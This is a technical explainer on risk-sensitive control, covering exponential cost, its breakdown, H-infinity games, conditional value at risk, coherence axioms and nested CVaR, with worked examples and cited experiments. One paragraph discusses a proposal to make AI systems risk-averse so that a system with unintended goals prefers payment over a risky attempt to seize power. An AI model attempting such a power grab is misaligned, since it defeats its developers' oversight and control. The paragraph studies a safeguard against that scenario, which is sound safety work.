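The steering cost is not random, so it comes out of the average unchanged as r·u². That leaves the average of exp(θq·y²/2). Write d = ax + u for the deviation before the gust arrives. Then y has a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ², and the average is an integral over y of a constant times the exponential of

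θq·y²/2 − (y − d)²/(2σ²).

The first term is the cost, which grows with y². The second comes from the probability of y, which shrinks. Together they multiply y² by −(1 − θqσ²)/(2σ²), so the integral is finite only when θqσ² is less than 1. In that case, completing the square gives

E[ exp(θq·y²/2) ] = (1 − θqσ²)^(−1/2) · exp( θq·d² / (2(1 − θqσ²)) ).

Taking the logarithm, multiplying by 2/θ and putting the steering cost back turns the objective into

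[ q/(1 − θqσ²) ]·(ax + u)² + r·u² − (1/θ)·log(1 − θqσ²).

The last term does not depend on u. The rest is an ordinary problem without noise, in which the state weight q has become Q = q/(1 − θqσ²). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best correction,

u = −[ Q/(Q + r) ]·ax.

The fraction in brackets is the feedback gain, the share of the expected deviation that the controller cancels. The results below use a starting deviation of 1, with a, q, r and σ² all equal to 1.

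| θ | State weight Q | Gain | Steering cost | Average cost of deviation | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.43 |

As θ rises from 0 to 0.9, the steering cost more than triples, while the standard deviation of the other cost falls by less than a fifth. Most of the variation in the other cost comes from the gust, which arrives after the correction.

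### Neurotic breakdown

At θ = 1, every action in this example has infinite cost. The probability of a very large deviation y shrinks roughly like exp(−y²/2), but its exponential cost grows like exp(y²/2), so larger and larger gusts keep adding to the average. Whittle called this *neurotic breakdown*. *Risk Sensitive Utility* explains it as the point where the decision maker's pessimism completely overrides the known statistics. (A negative θ makes an agent seek risk, and Moehle (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, describes a matching *euphoric breakdown*, where the cost falls to minus infinity.)

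The objective no longer ranks actions, just as an infinite catastrophe penalty fails to rank them when gusts are normally distributed. The vehicle itself is unaffected, and a controller that cancels the whole deviation still has an expected cost of 2 for any θ.

In the one-step problem, the exponential cost breaks down at θ = 1/(qσ²), so a safe choice of θ depends on how well the designer knows the noise. If θ = 0.5 and the standard deviation of the gusts turns out to be 1.42 instead of 1, the problem has no solution.

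Longer tasks break down at a smaller θ, because a gust at one step also raises the cost of later steps. With all constants equal to 1, working backwards gives a limit on θ of 1 for one step and 0.59 for two, and the limit approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows. At θ = 0.55, a one-step controller cancels 69% of the deviation, which looks reasonable, but the three-step problem has no solution. A designer who tunes θ on short runs can therefore pick a value that fails on long ones.

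The exponential cost breaks down only if the underlying cost has no upper limit. In the edge problem the agent can lose at most K, so the exponential cost of any margin is finite. Roulet and colleagues note that bounded dynamics likewise keep the objective finite at every θ.

When the cost is quadratic and the tails of the noise shrink more slowly than those of any normal distribution, exponential cost is infinite at every positive θ, however small the noise's variance. Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, object that the method therefore excludes the distributions that carry high risk. This is a serious objection when the goal is to prevent catastrophes, since rare, very large gusts are often the main reason to worry.

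### An opponent who chooses the gust

The one-step problem has the same solution as a game. An opponent sees the controller's correction, then chooses the gust and pays a charge of w²/(θσ²) for it. The controller solves

minimum over u of maximum over w of { q·(ax + u + w)² + r·u² − w²/(θσ²) }.

When θqσ² is less than 1, the opponent's best gust is

w = [ θqσ²/(1 − θqσ²) ]·(ax + u)

which always pushes the vehicle farther in the direction of its remaining deviation. Substituting this gust into the game gives the state weight q/(1 − θqσ²) again, so the best correction is the same. Roulet and colleagues state the equivalence for linear systems over many steps.

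The charge keeps the opponent's gusts plausible, because large gusts are unlikely and so incur a large charge. Moehle describes Whittle's version as a game in which nature trades pessimism against plausibility. With all constants equal to 1 and θ = 0.5, the correction leaves a deviation of 0.33 and the opponent adds another 0.33. At θ = 0.9, the correction leaves only 0.09, but the opponent adds 0.82. Once θ exceeds 1, a larger gust always adds more to the cost than to the charge, so the opponent can increase the cost net of the charge without limit.

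This game connects exponential cost to *H-infinity control*, in which the controller is designed for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. An H-infinity controller guarantees that, for a system starting on its line, the total cost never exceeds γ² times the sum of the squared gusts, so a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. In the game, γ² is the opponent's penalty per squared unit of gust, so γ² = 1/(θσ²), and a larger θ requires a smaller γ. For linear systems, *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) states that every γ above the smallest achievable one has an equivalent exponential-cost problem and an equivalent game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) expresses the breakdown point as a minimum γ above which some controller has finite cost.

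In the long version of the example, with all constants equal to 1, no controller can guarantee a ratio below 2, and a controller that cancels the whole deviation at every step achieves exactly 2. A γ² of 2 corresponds to θ = 0.5, the value at which the exponential cost breaks down for long tasks.

So raising θ moves the design from the average case towards the worst case. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* says that in 1999 Hansen and colleagues gave the exponential form a related economic interpretation, as a preference for decisions that hold up when the model is wrong. But this protection does not cover errors in the strength of the steering. In the long version of the example, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 increases the feedback gain from 0.62 to 1 and reduces the gain margin from 3.2 to 2.

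Moehle uses the game to go beyond quadratic costs and normal noise. At each step, his method looks for one bad but plausible sequence of disturbances and plans against it. In general this is only an approximation. In a test on a battery that powers an uncertain load, the method made very bad outcomes less likely with a negligible effect on average performance.

### A flying robot near breakdown

Tsiamis and colleagues simulated what happens as the exponential cost approaches breakdown. Their robot flies in a horizontal plane and has only noisy measurements of its position. The wind is normally distributed and varies much more in one direction than in the other. Over 3,000 steps, they recorded the cost of control effort and the state penalty, which grows with the robot's speed and its distance from the target.

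As θ rose towards 0.006, the robot used more effort and the state penalties fell. Beyond 0.006, raising θ for more safety would have been counterproductive, because effort and state penalties both rose. At θ = 0.01, close to breakdown, both became excessively large.

The one-step example has no such reversal. Its gain never exceeds 1, and its controller acts on an exact measurement of the deviation. Tsiamis and colleagues attribute the decline to the controller treating random noise as adversarial. The noisy measurements may also contribute, since an exponential-cost controller uses a deliberately biased estimate of the robot's position.

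Their alternative minimises expected cost while limiting how far the state penalty strays from its forecast one step earlier. They measure this by its variance and turn the limit into a price μ per unit of variance. In the one-step problem, the state weight then becomes

q + 4μq²σ².

The exponential weight q/(1 − θqσ²) expands to q + θq²σ² + θ²q³σ⁴ and so on. The variance limit therefore keeps only the first correction and drops the later ones, whose sum becomes infinite at breakdown. In the simulation, the variance-limited controller at μ = 0.5 had about the same state penalties as exponential cost at θ = 0.006 and used less effort. At μ = 100, it had its smallest state penalties and highest effort. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the controller remains stable at every μ when the noise is normally distributed.

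Tsiamis and colleagues also simulated occasional strong gusts. Four-fifths of the time the wind in the main direction averaged 30, and otherwise it averaged 80. The variance-limited controller held the robot upwind of its target to allow for the next gust, and tripled its position gain in that direction from 0.70 to 2.10. The exponential controller still allowed large deviations. This comparison is less fair because, as they acknowledge, they gave the exponential controller only the variance of the wind and used the formula for normal noise. A mixture of two normal distributions has a finite exponential cost for small θ, but no simple formula gives the best controller.

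Limiting variance can also go too far. In a smaller example from the same work, a robot on a line tries to stay near zero, and a gust of size β arrives with probability 1/β. For β = 10, the risk-neutral controller aims for −1. The squared displacement is then 1 nine times out of ten and 81 otherwise, with an average of 9. As the price on variance grows without limit, the controller aims for −5, and the squared displacement is 25 every time. This cuts the worst outcome by more than two-thirds but nearly triples the average. (Exponential cost approaches the same position as θ grows. This gust is bounded, so there is no breakdown.)

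The variance limit requires noise with a finite fourth moment, the average of its fourth power. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but the heavy-tailed gusts in the edge problem do not. The controller is also very hard to compute when the noise is not normal and measurements are incomplete. *State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Koumpis, Tsiamis and Kalogerias, 2022) gives a version that engineers can compute in advance, but its limits leave out the risk from errors in the estimated state.

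### People steering a noisy ball

The formula for the gain can be tested experimentally by varying the noise. At θ = 0 the gain does not depend on the noise variance, so a risk-neutral controller with quadratic costs corrects a given deviation equally hard at any noise level. When θ is positive, the gain rises with the noise variance. For example, with θ = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, raising σ² from 1 to 5 raises the gain from 0.53 to 0.67.

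Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, tested this on six people. Each participant held a robotic handle and guided a virtual ball towards the centre of a target line 15 centimetres away. The ball took one second to reach the line, while random forces pushed it sideways. Moving the hand left or right applied a force to the ball. This force cost points in proportion to its square, as did the distance by which the ball missed the centre. The screen showed both costs, and the experimenters told participants to keep their average total as low as possible.

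The experiment combined two noise levels with two penalty levels for control, giving four conditions. Each person completed 350 trials per condition. Nagengast and colleagues used the last 250 trials of each condition to estimate how strongly each person's hand responded to the ball's position and velocity 150 milliseconds earlier.

When the penalty on control was low, five of the six participants corrected the same positional error significantly more strongly under high noise, as an exponential-cost controller with positive θ would. When the penalty was high, four of the six did. No participant's response to velocity changed significantly, but the model predicts only a small change there. The values of θ that the researchers inferred from the two penalty levels agreed for five participants.

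Nagengast and colleagues also checked other explanations. The early trials showed no sign that participants had adapted incompletely to the link between hand and force, which the experiment scaled differently at the two noise levels. Participants' corrections made right-angle hits on the line less common, which counts against the idea that they wanted the ball to hit it that way. A simulated risk-neutral controller with realistic delays and sensory noise did not reproduce the pattern.

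The experiment is good evidence against the standard risk-neutral model with quadratic costs, but weaker evidence for exponential cost. Someone who minimised the average fourth power of the miss would also correct harder when noise increased. Nagengast and colleagues acknowledge that risk sensitivity depends on the experimenter's cost scale, and that their results might also reflect distrust of a model of the ball's motion. With six participants who could lose only points, the experiment also provides little evidence about how people behave near a real precipice.

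*Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a later experiment in which people had to infer a target's position from noisy feedback, and some responses had higher costs than others. Participants leaned towards the lower-cost responses when they were more uncertain.

### A curve or a large weight

Under normal gusts, an agent with θ = 0.01 and K = 1,000 chooses almost the same margin as a risk-neutral agent with a penalty of 2.2 million. The edge problem has only one possible loss, so applying an exponential to all costs has the same effect as increasing the penalty for that loss.

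The two approaches give different results once losses come in several sizes. A large weight on one catastrophe changes only the loss that the designer has named, while an exponential cost also increases the weight of large losses that nobody listed separately, as long as the model includes them and gets their sizes roughly right. With an exponential cost at θ = 0.01, a small chance of losing 10 counts as if the loss were 10.5. A loss of 100 counts as 172, a loss of 1,000 as 2.2 million and a loss of 2,000 as 49 billion.

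Errors in those sizes can also make the safety margin too large. If the designer sets K at 10,000 when the true figure is 1,000, a risk-neutral agent's margin rises from 3.46 to 4.07, while the margin of an agent with θ = 0.01 rises from 5.23 to 14.4. The exponential curve also affects everyday decisions that involve no catastrophe. At θ = 0.01, a normally distributed cost with a standard deviation of 10 carries a surcharge of 0.5.

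Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to approximate the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth, so that a system with goals its developers did not intend would prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a risky attempt at seizing power. With α = 0.01, a 51% chance of about $394 is worth as much as a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. Maximizing this utility is equivalent to minimizing exponential cost with θ = α, if losses are counted as negative wealth. The proposal relies on the flat part of the curve, where further gains add almost no utility. A controller near an edge instead relies on the steep part, where each further loss of the same size lowers utility by more than the last.

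## Conditional value at risk

Designers find the parameter θ of exponential cost hard to choose because it has no everyday meaning. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) replaces θ with a tail fraction α. If α is 5%, the agent minimises its average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes and ignores the other 95%. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) argue that CVaR is easier to interpret than an exponential utility, especially when a control system has to meet a specific safety requirement.

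### From a quantile to an average

CVaR builds on value at risk (VaR), the quantile introduced earlier: the smallest value that a random cost X exceeds with probability at most α. (Some papers write 1 − α for the tail fraction, so CVaR "at 95%" and "at 5%" can be the same quantity.)

Suppose a trip has ten equally likely costs: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 20 and 52. The expected cost is 10. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of 20 and 52, so CVaR is 36. VaR is 8, because exactly 20% of outcomes cost more than that. If the worst cost rose from 52 to 520, CVaR would rise to 270 and VaR would still be 8. When the worst fraction α includes only part of an outcome's probability, CVaR weights the outcome by that part. At α = 0.25, the average includes the full probability of 52 and 20 but only half the probability of 8, which gives 30.4.

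Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same number without sorting the outcomes first:

CVaR(X) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[(X − ν)⁺] / α }

Here (X − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. The value ν is like money set aside before the trip, and the expectation is the average overrun. Dividing by α gives that overrun more weight. With α = 0.2, each unit of expected overrun adds 5 to the total.

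| Reserve ν | Expected overrun | Overrun divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 46.0 |

Adding one unit to the reserve ν adds 1 to the total and subtracts P(X > ν)/α from it. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of outcomes lie above ν, so the minimum is at VaR. In this example, any reserve between 8 and 20 gives the same total, because exactly two of the ten outcomes lie above it.

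For a fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary average, and a planner can search for the best action and ν together. If the model is a finite list of scenarios and the costs are linear, this search becomes a linear program. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) say in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that such techniques make many large calculations practical.

### A worst case over probability models

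CVaR also equals the highest expected cost under any probability model that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as the designer's own model does:

CVaR(X) = maximum over Q of E_Q[X], where Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω

P is the designer's model and Q is an alternative to it. In the trip example each outcome has probability 0.1 under P, so at α = 0.2 an alternative model can raise an outcome's probability to at most 0.5. The worst such model gives the costs 52 and 20 a probability of 0.5 each, so the expected cost is again 36.

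So a designer can also choose α according to how wrong the model might be. Choosing α = 0.05 protects against any model in which bad outcomes are up to twenty times as likely as expected. It does not protect against disasters the designer left out, because an outcome with probability zero in the original model has probability zero in all the others.

VaR also has a worst-case form, which Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* for an agent that maximises utility. In terms of cost, the agent picks a set of outcomes with a total probability of at least 1 − α and plans for the worst outcome in that set. VaR is the lowest worst-case cost among all such sets. For the trip, the best set contains the eight lowest-cost outcomes, the worst of which costs 8. It leaves out the outcomes that cost 20 and 52, the only two that count towards CVaR.

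### Coherence

Financial mathematicians call a measure of risk *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms. *Monotonicity* means that a plan is at least as risky as another if it costs at least as much in every outcome. *Translation invariance* means that adding a cost that is the same in every outcome raises the risk by that amount. *Positive homogeneity* means that multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. *Subadditivity* means that the risk of two costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

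CVaR satisfies all four, but VaR fails subadditivity. Suppose two cars each have an independent 3% chance of a crash that costs 100. At α = 5%, the VaR of each car is zero. The chance of at least one crash is 5.9%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An operator who measured risk by VaR could therefore report zero risk by assessing each car separately. The CVaR of each car is 60 and that of the pair is 101.8, which is less than the sum of 120.

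### The case for applying the axioms to robots

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robots should assess risk by these four axioms and two more. They point to finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014. To apply the argument to robots, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot starts work, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the robot's potential costs. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk, and each axiom becomes a claim about what a sensible agency would require.

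The argument assumes that all costs are measured in money. This gives a clear meaning to adding and multiplying costs, and it makes risk easier to insure. But a catastrophe may involve deaths or lasting damage to a river. People who disagree about the price of these will disagree about the deposit, so the problem of choosing K remains.

Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to dispute. If one car costs more than another in both sun and rain, its deposit should not be smaller. Yet some natural risk measures, such as the mean plus the variance, violate it. Under that measure, a cost equally likely to be 0 or 10 has a risk of 30, while a certain cost of 10 has a risk of only 10. The main complaint about monotonicity is that it rarely helps choose between real policies, because a cautious policy usually costs more on ordinary days and less on bad ones.

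Conditional value at risk, like exponential cost, is translation invariant, so the agency must add exactly 100 to the deposit for a known fee of 100. That is reasonable for an owner with plenty of money, but less so for an agent close to a limit. A drone that uses part of its battery on a detour has less left for headwinds and may need to be more cautious for the rest of the flight.

Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by treating scaling as a change of units. Switching from dollars to cents doesn't change the harm, but doubling the actual damage may more than double the harm. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* cites the belief that large, rare sewer overflows do disproportionate ecological harm compared with small, frequent ones. A designer could account for this by making the cost rise faster than the overflow volume.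 However, Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping costs carelessly can make a robot behave irrationally, which is one reason they wanted axioms.

Their argument for subadditivity is that one robot can make up for the failure of another. The axiom compares the same two costs added together and taken separately, so it is no objection that two robots working side by side may collide. A better objection is that a joint deposit can leave more unpaid than two separate ones. For the two cars above, CVaR gives a joint deposit of 101.8, compared with a total of 120 for separate deposits. If both cars crash, the joint deposit leaves 98.2 unpaid, whereas the separate deposits would have left 80.

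*Comonotone additivity*, one of the two additional axioms, requires the deposits for costs that always rise and fall together to add up exactly. If a single gust wrecks either both cars or neither, their joint CVaR is 120, twice the CVaR for one car. A regulator might want a larger deposit than this, since a storm that disables all of a city's ambulances at once is worse than losing them one at a time. Subadditivity already rules out a larger deposit, so the designer has to include the extra harm in the costs.

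The last axiom, *law invariance*, requires equal deposits for any two robots with the same distribution of costs. It assumes that the distribution is known. An agency might reasonably ask for a larger deposit when a crash rate is estimated from ten hours of testing than when the same rate is estimated from a million hours. Majumdar and Pavone note that people dislike uncertainty about the probabilities.

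Positive homogeneity seems the weakest of these premises for catastrophes, where harm often grows faster than damage. Exponential cost violates this axiom and others, whereas VaR violates only subadditivity. Someone who accepts all six axioms still has to decide how cautious the robot should be, because expected cost, the worst case and CVaR at every α satisfy them.

### CVaR in the edge problem

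The arithmetic in this part applies the definition directly to the edge problem and does not come from a published study. The agent pays c·m for certain and loses K with probability p, so

CVaR = c·m + K·p/α if p is at most α, and

CVaR = c·m + K if p is greater than α.

In the first case, all falls lie within the worst fraction α of outcomes and together make up a share p/α of it. The agent then behaves exactly like a risk-neutral agent with a penalty of K/α. With c = 1, K = 10⁴ and α = 0.05, this penalty is 200,000. Under normal gusts, the best margin rises from 4.07 to 4.75, and the chance of falling drops from about 23 in a million to one in a million. Reducing α to 0.001 raises the margin only to 5.51. Under the heavy-tailed gusts, switching from expected cost to CVaR at α = 0.05 raises the best margin from 27 to 74.

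(A related bound holds more generally. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* uses the fact that the CVaR of any cost that is never negative is at most its expected value divided by α.)

An agent that minimised VaR at α = 0.05 would do much worse. Once the chance of falling drops to 5%, VaR no longer includes K, so the agent would choose a margin of 1.64 and fall once in twenty tries, whether K was ten thousand or a hundred million.

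CVaR fails badly when every available action leaves p above α, because it then ignores differences in p. Suppose an aircraft in trouble has a 90% chance of crashing, and a manoeuvre that costs 50 would reduce this to 10%. With K = 10⁴, the manoeuvre lowers the expected cost from 9,000 to 1,050. But at α = 0.05 it raises the CVaR from 10,000 to 10,050, because the worst 5% of outcomes are all crashes either way. An agent minimising CVaR therefore skips the manoeuvre and leaves the risk at 90%. The alternative models that CVaR considers can make an outcome up to twenty times as likely, so they can make a crash with probability 0.1 certain.

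The same flat region can keep a search algorithm from finding a safe margin even when one is available. An agent that starts at the edge, with m = 0, has a CVaR of 10,000. As it moves away, its CVaR rises slightly, to 10,001.6 at a margin of 1.64, then falls to 4,552 at a margin of 2. An algorithm that takes small steps to reduce CVaR would therefore stay at the edge.

Combining CVaR with expected cost removes this weakness. With a weight of 0.9 on CVaR and 0.1 on expected cost, the aircraft's objective falls from 9,900 to 9,150 if it performs the manoeuvre. The mixture still satisfies all six axioms. Chapman and colleagues find such mixtures less intuitive than a single CVaR, but that seems a minor drawback for an agent that may face an emergency.

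### Failures of different sizes

When every failure is equally bad and p stays below α, CVaR only rescales the catastrophe penalty. It becomes a different objective when failures vary in severity. Suppose one route has a 20% chance of a loss of 100, and another has a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 20 and 10, so a risk-neutral agent takes the second route. Multiplying both losses by 1/α does not change its choice. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 100 for the first route and 200 for the second, so an agent that minimises CVaR takes the first.

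A designer could get the same choice by raising only the penalty for the larger loss, but no single penalty would reproduce CVaR's choices in general. This is because the weight CVaR gives to one loss depends on the other possible outcomes. At α = 0.05, the two routes have equal CVaR when the chance of the larger loss is 0.5%. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent at the same point if the penalty for the larger loss were 4,000. If the chance of the smaller loss were 10% instead of 20%, the CVaR of both routes would be unchanged, but the penalty that makes a risk-neutral agent indifferent would fall to 2,000.

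Chapman and colleagues apply CVaR to a system that may be unable to stay within its desired range. They take the largest departure from that range during each run and average it over the worst fraction α of runs. In a stormwater system, for instance, the highest water level can indicate how far a flood will spread. Building drains for the largest possible flow may be too expensive, but engineers can design for the average peak level over the worst 5% of storms.

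### Planning from sampled futures

For most real systems, nobody can write down the distribution of the cost, so planners estimate CVaR from simulations. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) does this for a drone and a car. Its planner draws M random scenarios and searches for one set of control inputs for all of them, minimising average control effort subject to a limit on CVaR.

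The drone has to fly past three obstacles of uncertain shape to reach a goal while carrying a load of unknown mass through random disturbances. For each simulated flight, the planner records how close the drone comes to an obstacle, as a negative number, or how far it goes into one at the deepest point, as a positive number. It requires the CVaR of this number to be at most zero. This guarantees that at most a fraction α of flights end in collision, since otherwise the worst fraction α would all be collisions and the CVaR would be positive. In the driving task, the car has to keep a minimum distance from a pedestrian whose tendency to avoid cars is unknown.

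Lew and colleagues ran each setting 30 times with 50 scenarios and tested the resulting plans on 10,000 new scenarios. They compared their method with a more traditional planner that treats the state as normally distributed and divides the allowed risk among separate constraints. The results below are medians, and a violation means colliding or coming closer than the minimum distance.

| Task and α | Violations, CVaR planner | Effort | Violations, traditional planner | Effort |
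|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| Drone, 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| Drone, 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| Drone, 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |
| Car, 1% | 0.2% | 56.3 | 0.0% | 60.2 |
| Car, 2% | 0.3% | 56.1 | 0.0% | 58.1 |
| Car, 5% | 0.8% | 53.5 | 0.3% | 55.0 |
| Car, 10% | 3.1% | 50.9 | 1.2% | 52.5 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty used less effort (31.4 for the drone and 42.5 for the car) but violated the constraints in 73.8% of drone tests and 53.1% of car tests. The CVaR planner kept violations below α in every setting. Lew and colleagues call the traditional planner overly conservative, and in most settings it used more effort than the CVaR planner to achieve a lower risk than α requires. But for the drone at α = 5%, the traditional planner had fewer collisions and used less effort than the CVaR planner.

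CVaR also made the optimisation easier. The depth of entry changes gradually, so standard software can follow its slope. A count of collisions jumps whenever one scenario crosses from safe to unsafe, so an algorithm can't use it to tell which way to move.

### Why small tails need many samples

Too few samples may explain the drone's poor result at α = 5%. The worst 5% of 50 scenarios is only two and a half scenarios, so a few unusual draws can determine the plan. For the car, the worst 2% is a single scenario and the worst 1% is half of one. In both cases the estimated CVaR is the cost of the worst scenario, so the planner's constraint was the same at α = 1% and α = 2%, and the results in those two rows are nearly identical, as expected.

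The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula divides the expected overrun by α, which magnifies sampling error. If costs are normally distributed, estimating the mean with a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 100 samples. Estimating CVaR with the same standard error takes about 600 samples at α = 0.05 and about 14,000 at α = 0.001. Heavy tails increase the error further, because a few very large costs can dominate the average.

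The planner also chooses the plan that does best on its own samples, so the plan will tend to do worse on new ones. In the drone tests, the median CVaR on new scenarios was between 0.00 and 0.04, although the planner had required it to be at most zero. Lew and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as M grows, but halving their bound on the error takes four times as many samples. They describe the bound as conservative and consider 50 samples enough in practice. That may be true at α = 10%, but 50 samples are too few to estimate the risk of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe reliably.

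### CVaR and exponential cost on the same tasks

*On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* compares the two objectives on two simulated systems. One is a heater that should keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour. The other is a pump that moves stormwater between two tanks for four hours, and the penalty is the volume of water released into a sewer that also carries untreated wastewater. For each objective, Smith and Chapman computed the best policy at several levels of caution, then simulated ten million runs from each starting state.

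The experiments tested whether exponential cost trades a higher mean for a lower variance, as its approximation for small θ suggests. In the heating task, it did so over a wide range of θ when the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C. When the room started at 20.5 °C or above, the trade-off was negligible and held only for small θ. At larger θ, the mean and variance both rose. In the stormwater task, both rose with θ when the tanks started at 2 and 5 feet. A designer who raises θ to make costs more predictable may therefore make them less predictable and higher on average. The exponential objective can still be working as defined in these cases, since a large θ puts most of the weight on the most extreme costs.

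The study tested CVaR with values of α from 0.999 down to 0.005. As α fell, VaR rose and the expected overrun above it fell, consistently across starting states. This is weaker evidence for CVaR than it may appear, because any fixed distribution of costs would show the same pattern, even if the policy never changed.

Solving the heating problem took 2 minutes with exponential cost and 25 minutes with CVaR. The stormwater problem took 10 minutes with exponential cost and 136 hours with CVaR, although Smith and Chapman had made little effort to speed up their code. They consider CVaR a better match for stormwater rules, which often refer to ten-year and hundred-year storms, but too slow to compute for larger drainage systems. Most of the extra time comes from tracking the accumulated cost, which affects whether a run ends up among the worst 5%. The planner has to solve the problem for every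 combination of water levels and accumulated cost, which made the stormwater grid 491 times as large.

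## Conditional value at risk over many steps

An agent that ignores the accumulated cost and minimises the CVaR of the remaining costs at each step may abandon its plan partway through, even though nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. However, tracking the accumulated cost makes planning slow.

### A plan abandoned in a storm

Suppose an agent steers a boat and minimises CVaR at α = 0.1. With probability 0.9 the weather stays calm and the trip costs nothing. With probability 0.1 the boat meets a storm, and the agent must either turn back, which costs 10, or press on, which costs 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise.

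Before leaving harbour, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to press on, one trip in 200 costs 100. Those trips make up a twentieth of the worst tenth, so the CVaR is 5. If it plans to turn back, every trip in the worst tenth costs 10, so the CVaR is 10. The agent therefore plans to press on.

Once the storm arrives, calm trips are no longer possible, so the worst tenth now means the worst tenth of outcomes in a storm, and half of these cost 100. Pressing on has a CVaR of 50 and turning back still has one of 10, so the agent turns back. It changes its plan even though it knew every probability in advance and has learned only which of the two kinds of weather occurred. A risk-neutral agent would press on whether it decided in harbour or at sea, because in a storm pressing on costs 5 on average and turning back costs 10.

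Designers can respond to this failure of time consistency in several ways. A *committed* agent minimises the CVaR of the whole trip once, at the start, and carries out that plan. It presses on. A *reapplied* agent calculates the CVaR of the remaining cost afresh at every step, always with the same α. It turns back, whatever it planned in harbour. A *nested* agent also uses the same α at every step, but it works backwards and treats the CVaR of each later stage as if it were a known cost:

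CVaR[ C₁ + CVaR[ C₂ + CVaR[ C₃ + … ] ] ]

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and each inner CVaR depends on the state the agent has reached. In the storm, the nested agent gives pressing on a score of 50 and turning back a score of 10. In harbour, it asks for the CVaR of a 10% chance of each score, which is again 50 and 10. It plans to turn back, and in a storm it does so.

### Why nesting compounds

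At α = 0.1, CVaR can weight an outcome at up to ten times its real probability. A nested agent can apply this factor at every step. In the storm example, it multiplies the probability of the storm by ten, then multiplies the probability of losing 100 within the storm by ten, so it treats a one-in-200 loss as an even chance. If a disaster required three unlucky steps in a row, each with a probability of 10%, the agent would treat a one-in-a-thousand event as certain.

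*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a chain of stages that shows the same effect with small stakes. Each stage has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. The scores below use α = 0.1, so each is the average gain in the worst tenth of cases, and higher is better.

| Stages | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1 |
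| 2 | −0.20 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −4 |

Over several stages the gains usually outweigh the losses, so the CVaR of the total rises. The nested agent expects to lose at every stage. The reversal happens whenever α is below 0.2. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people may be extremely cautious because they divide a problem into many steps and judge each one pessimistically. If so, thinking about the whole sequence at once should make them bolder.

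Nesting doesn't make an agent more cautious in every problem, though. Gagne and Dayan also consider a single reward at the end of a chain, with a 5% chance of dying at each step. At α = 0.1, the nested agent treats this as a 50% chance of dying at every step, so it values a reward of 1 at 0.5 from one step away and at 0.25 from two. The CVaR of the whole run is lower, at only 0.025 over two steps, because the 9.75% of runs that end in death make up nearly all of the worst tenth. Over three steps it is zero, because more than a tenth of runs end in death. A committed agent then has no reason to lower the risk slightly, as with the aircraft in trouble that skipped its manoeuvre, but the nested agent still does.

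### Routes around a lava pit

In an early simulation, Gagne and Dayan (2021) compared all three agents on a grid. Each agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal on the right, with a lava pit along the bottom row. It sometimes moves in an unintended direction, so a direct route is dangerous.

With the same α, the nested agent was by far the most cautious. It went straight to the top of the grid, crossed there and came down to the goal. The committed agent took a riskier route at first but stayed farther from the pit towards the end. The reapplied agent was less cautious than the nested agent and, unlike the committed agent, did not become more cautious near the end.

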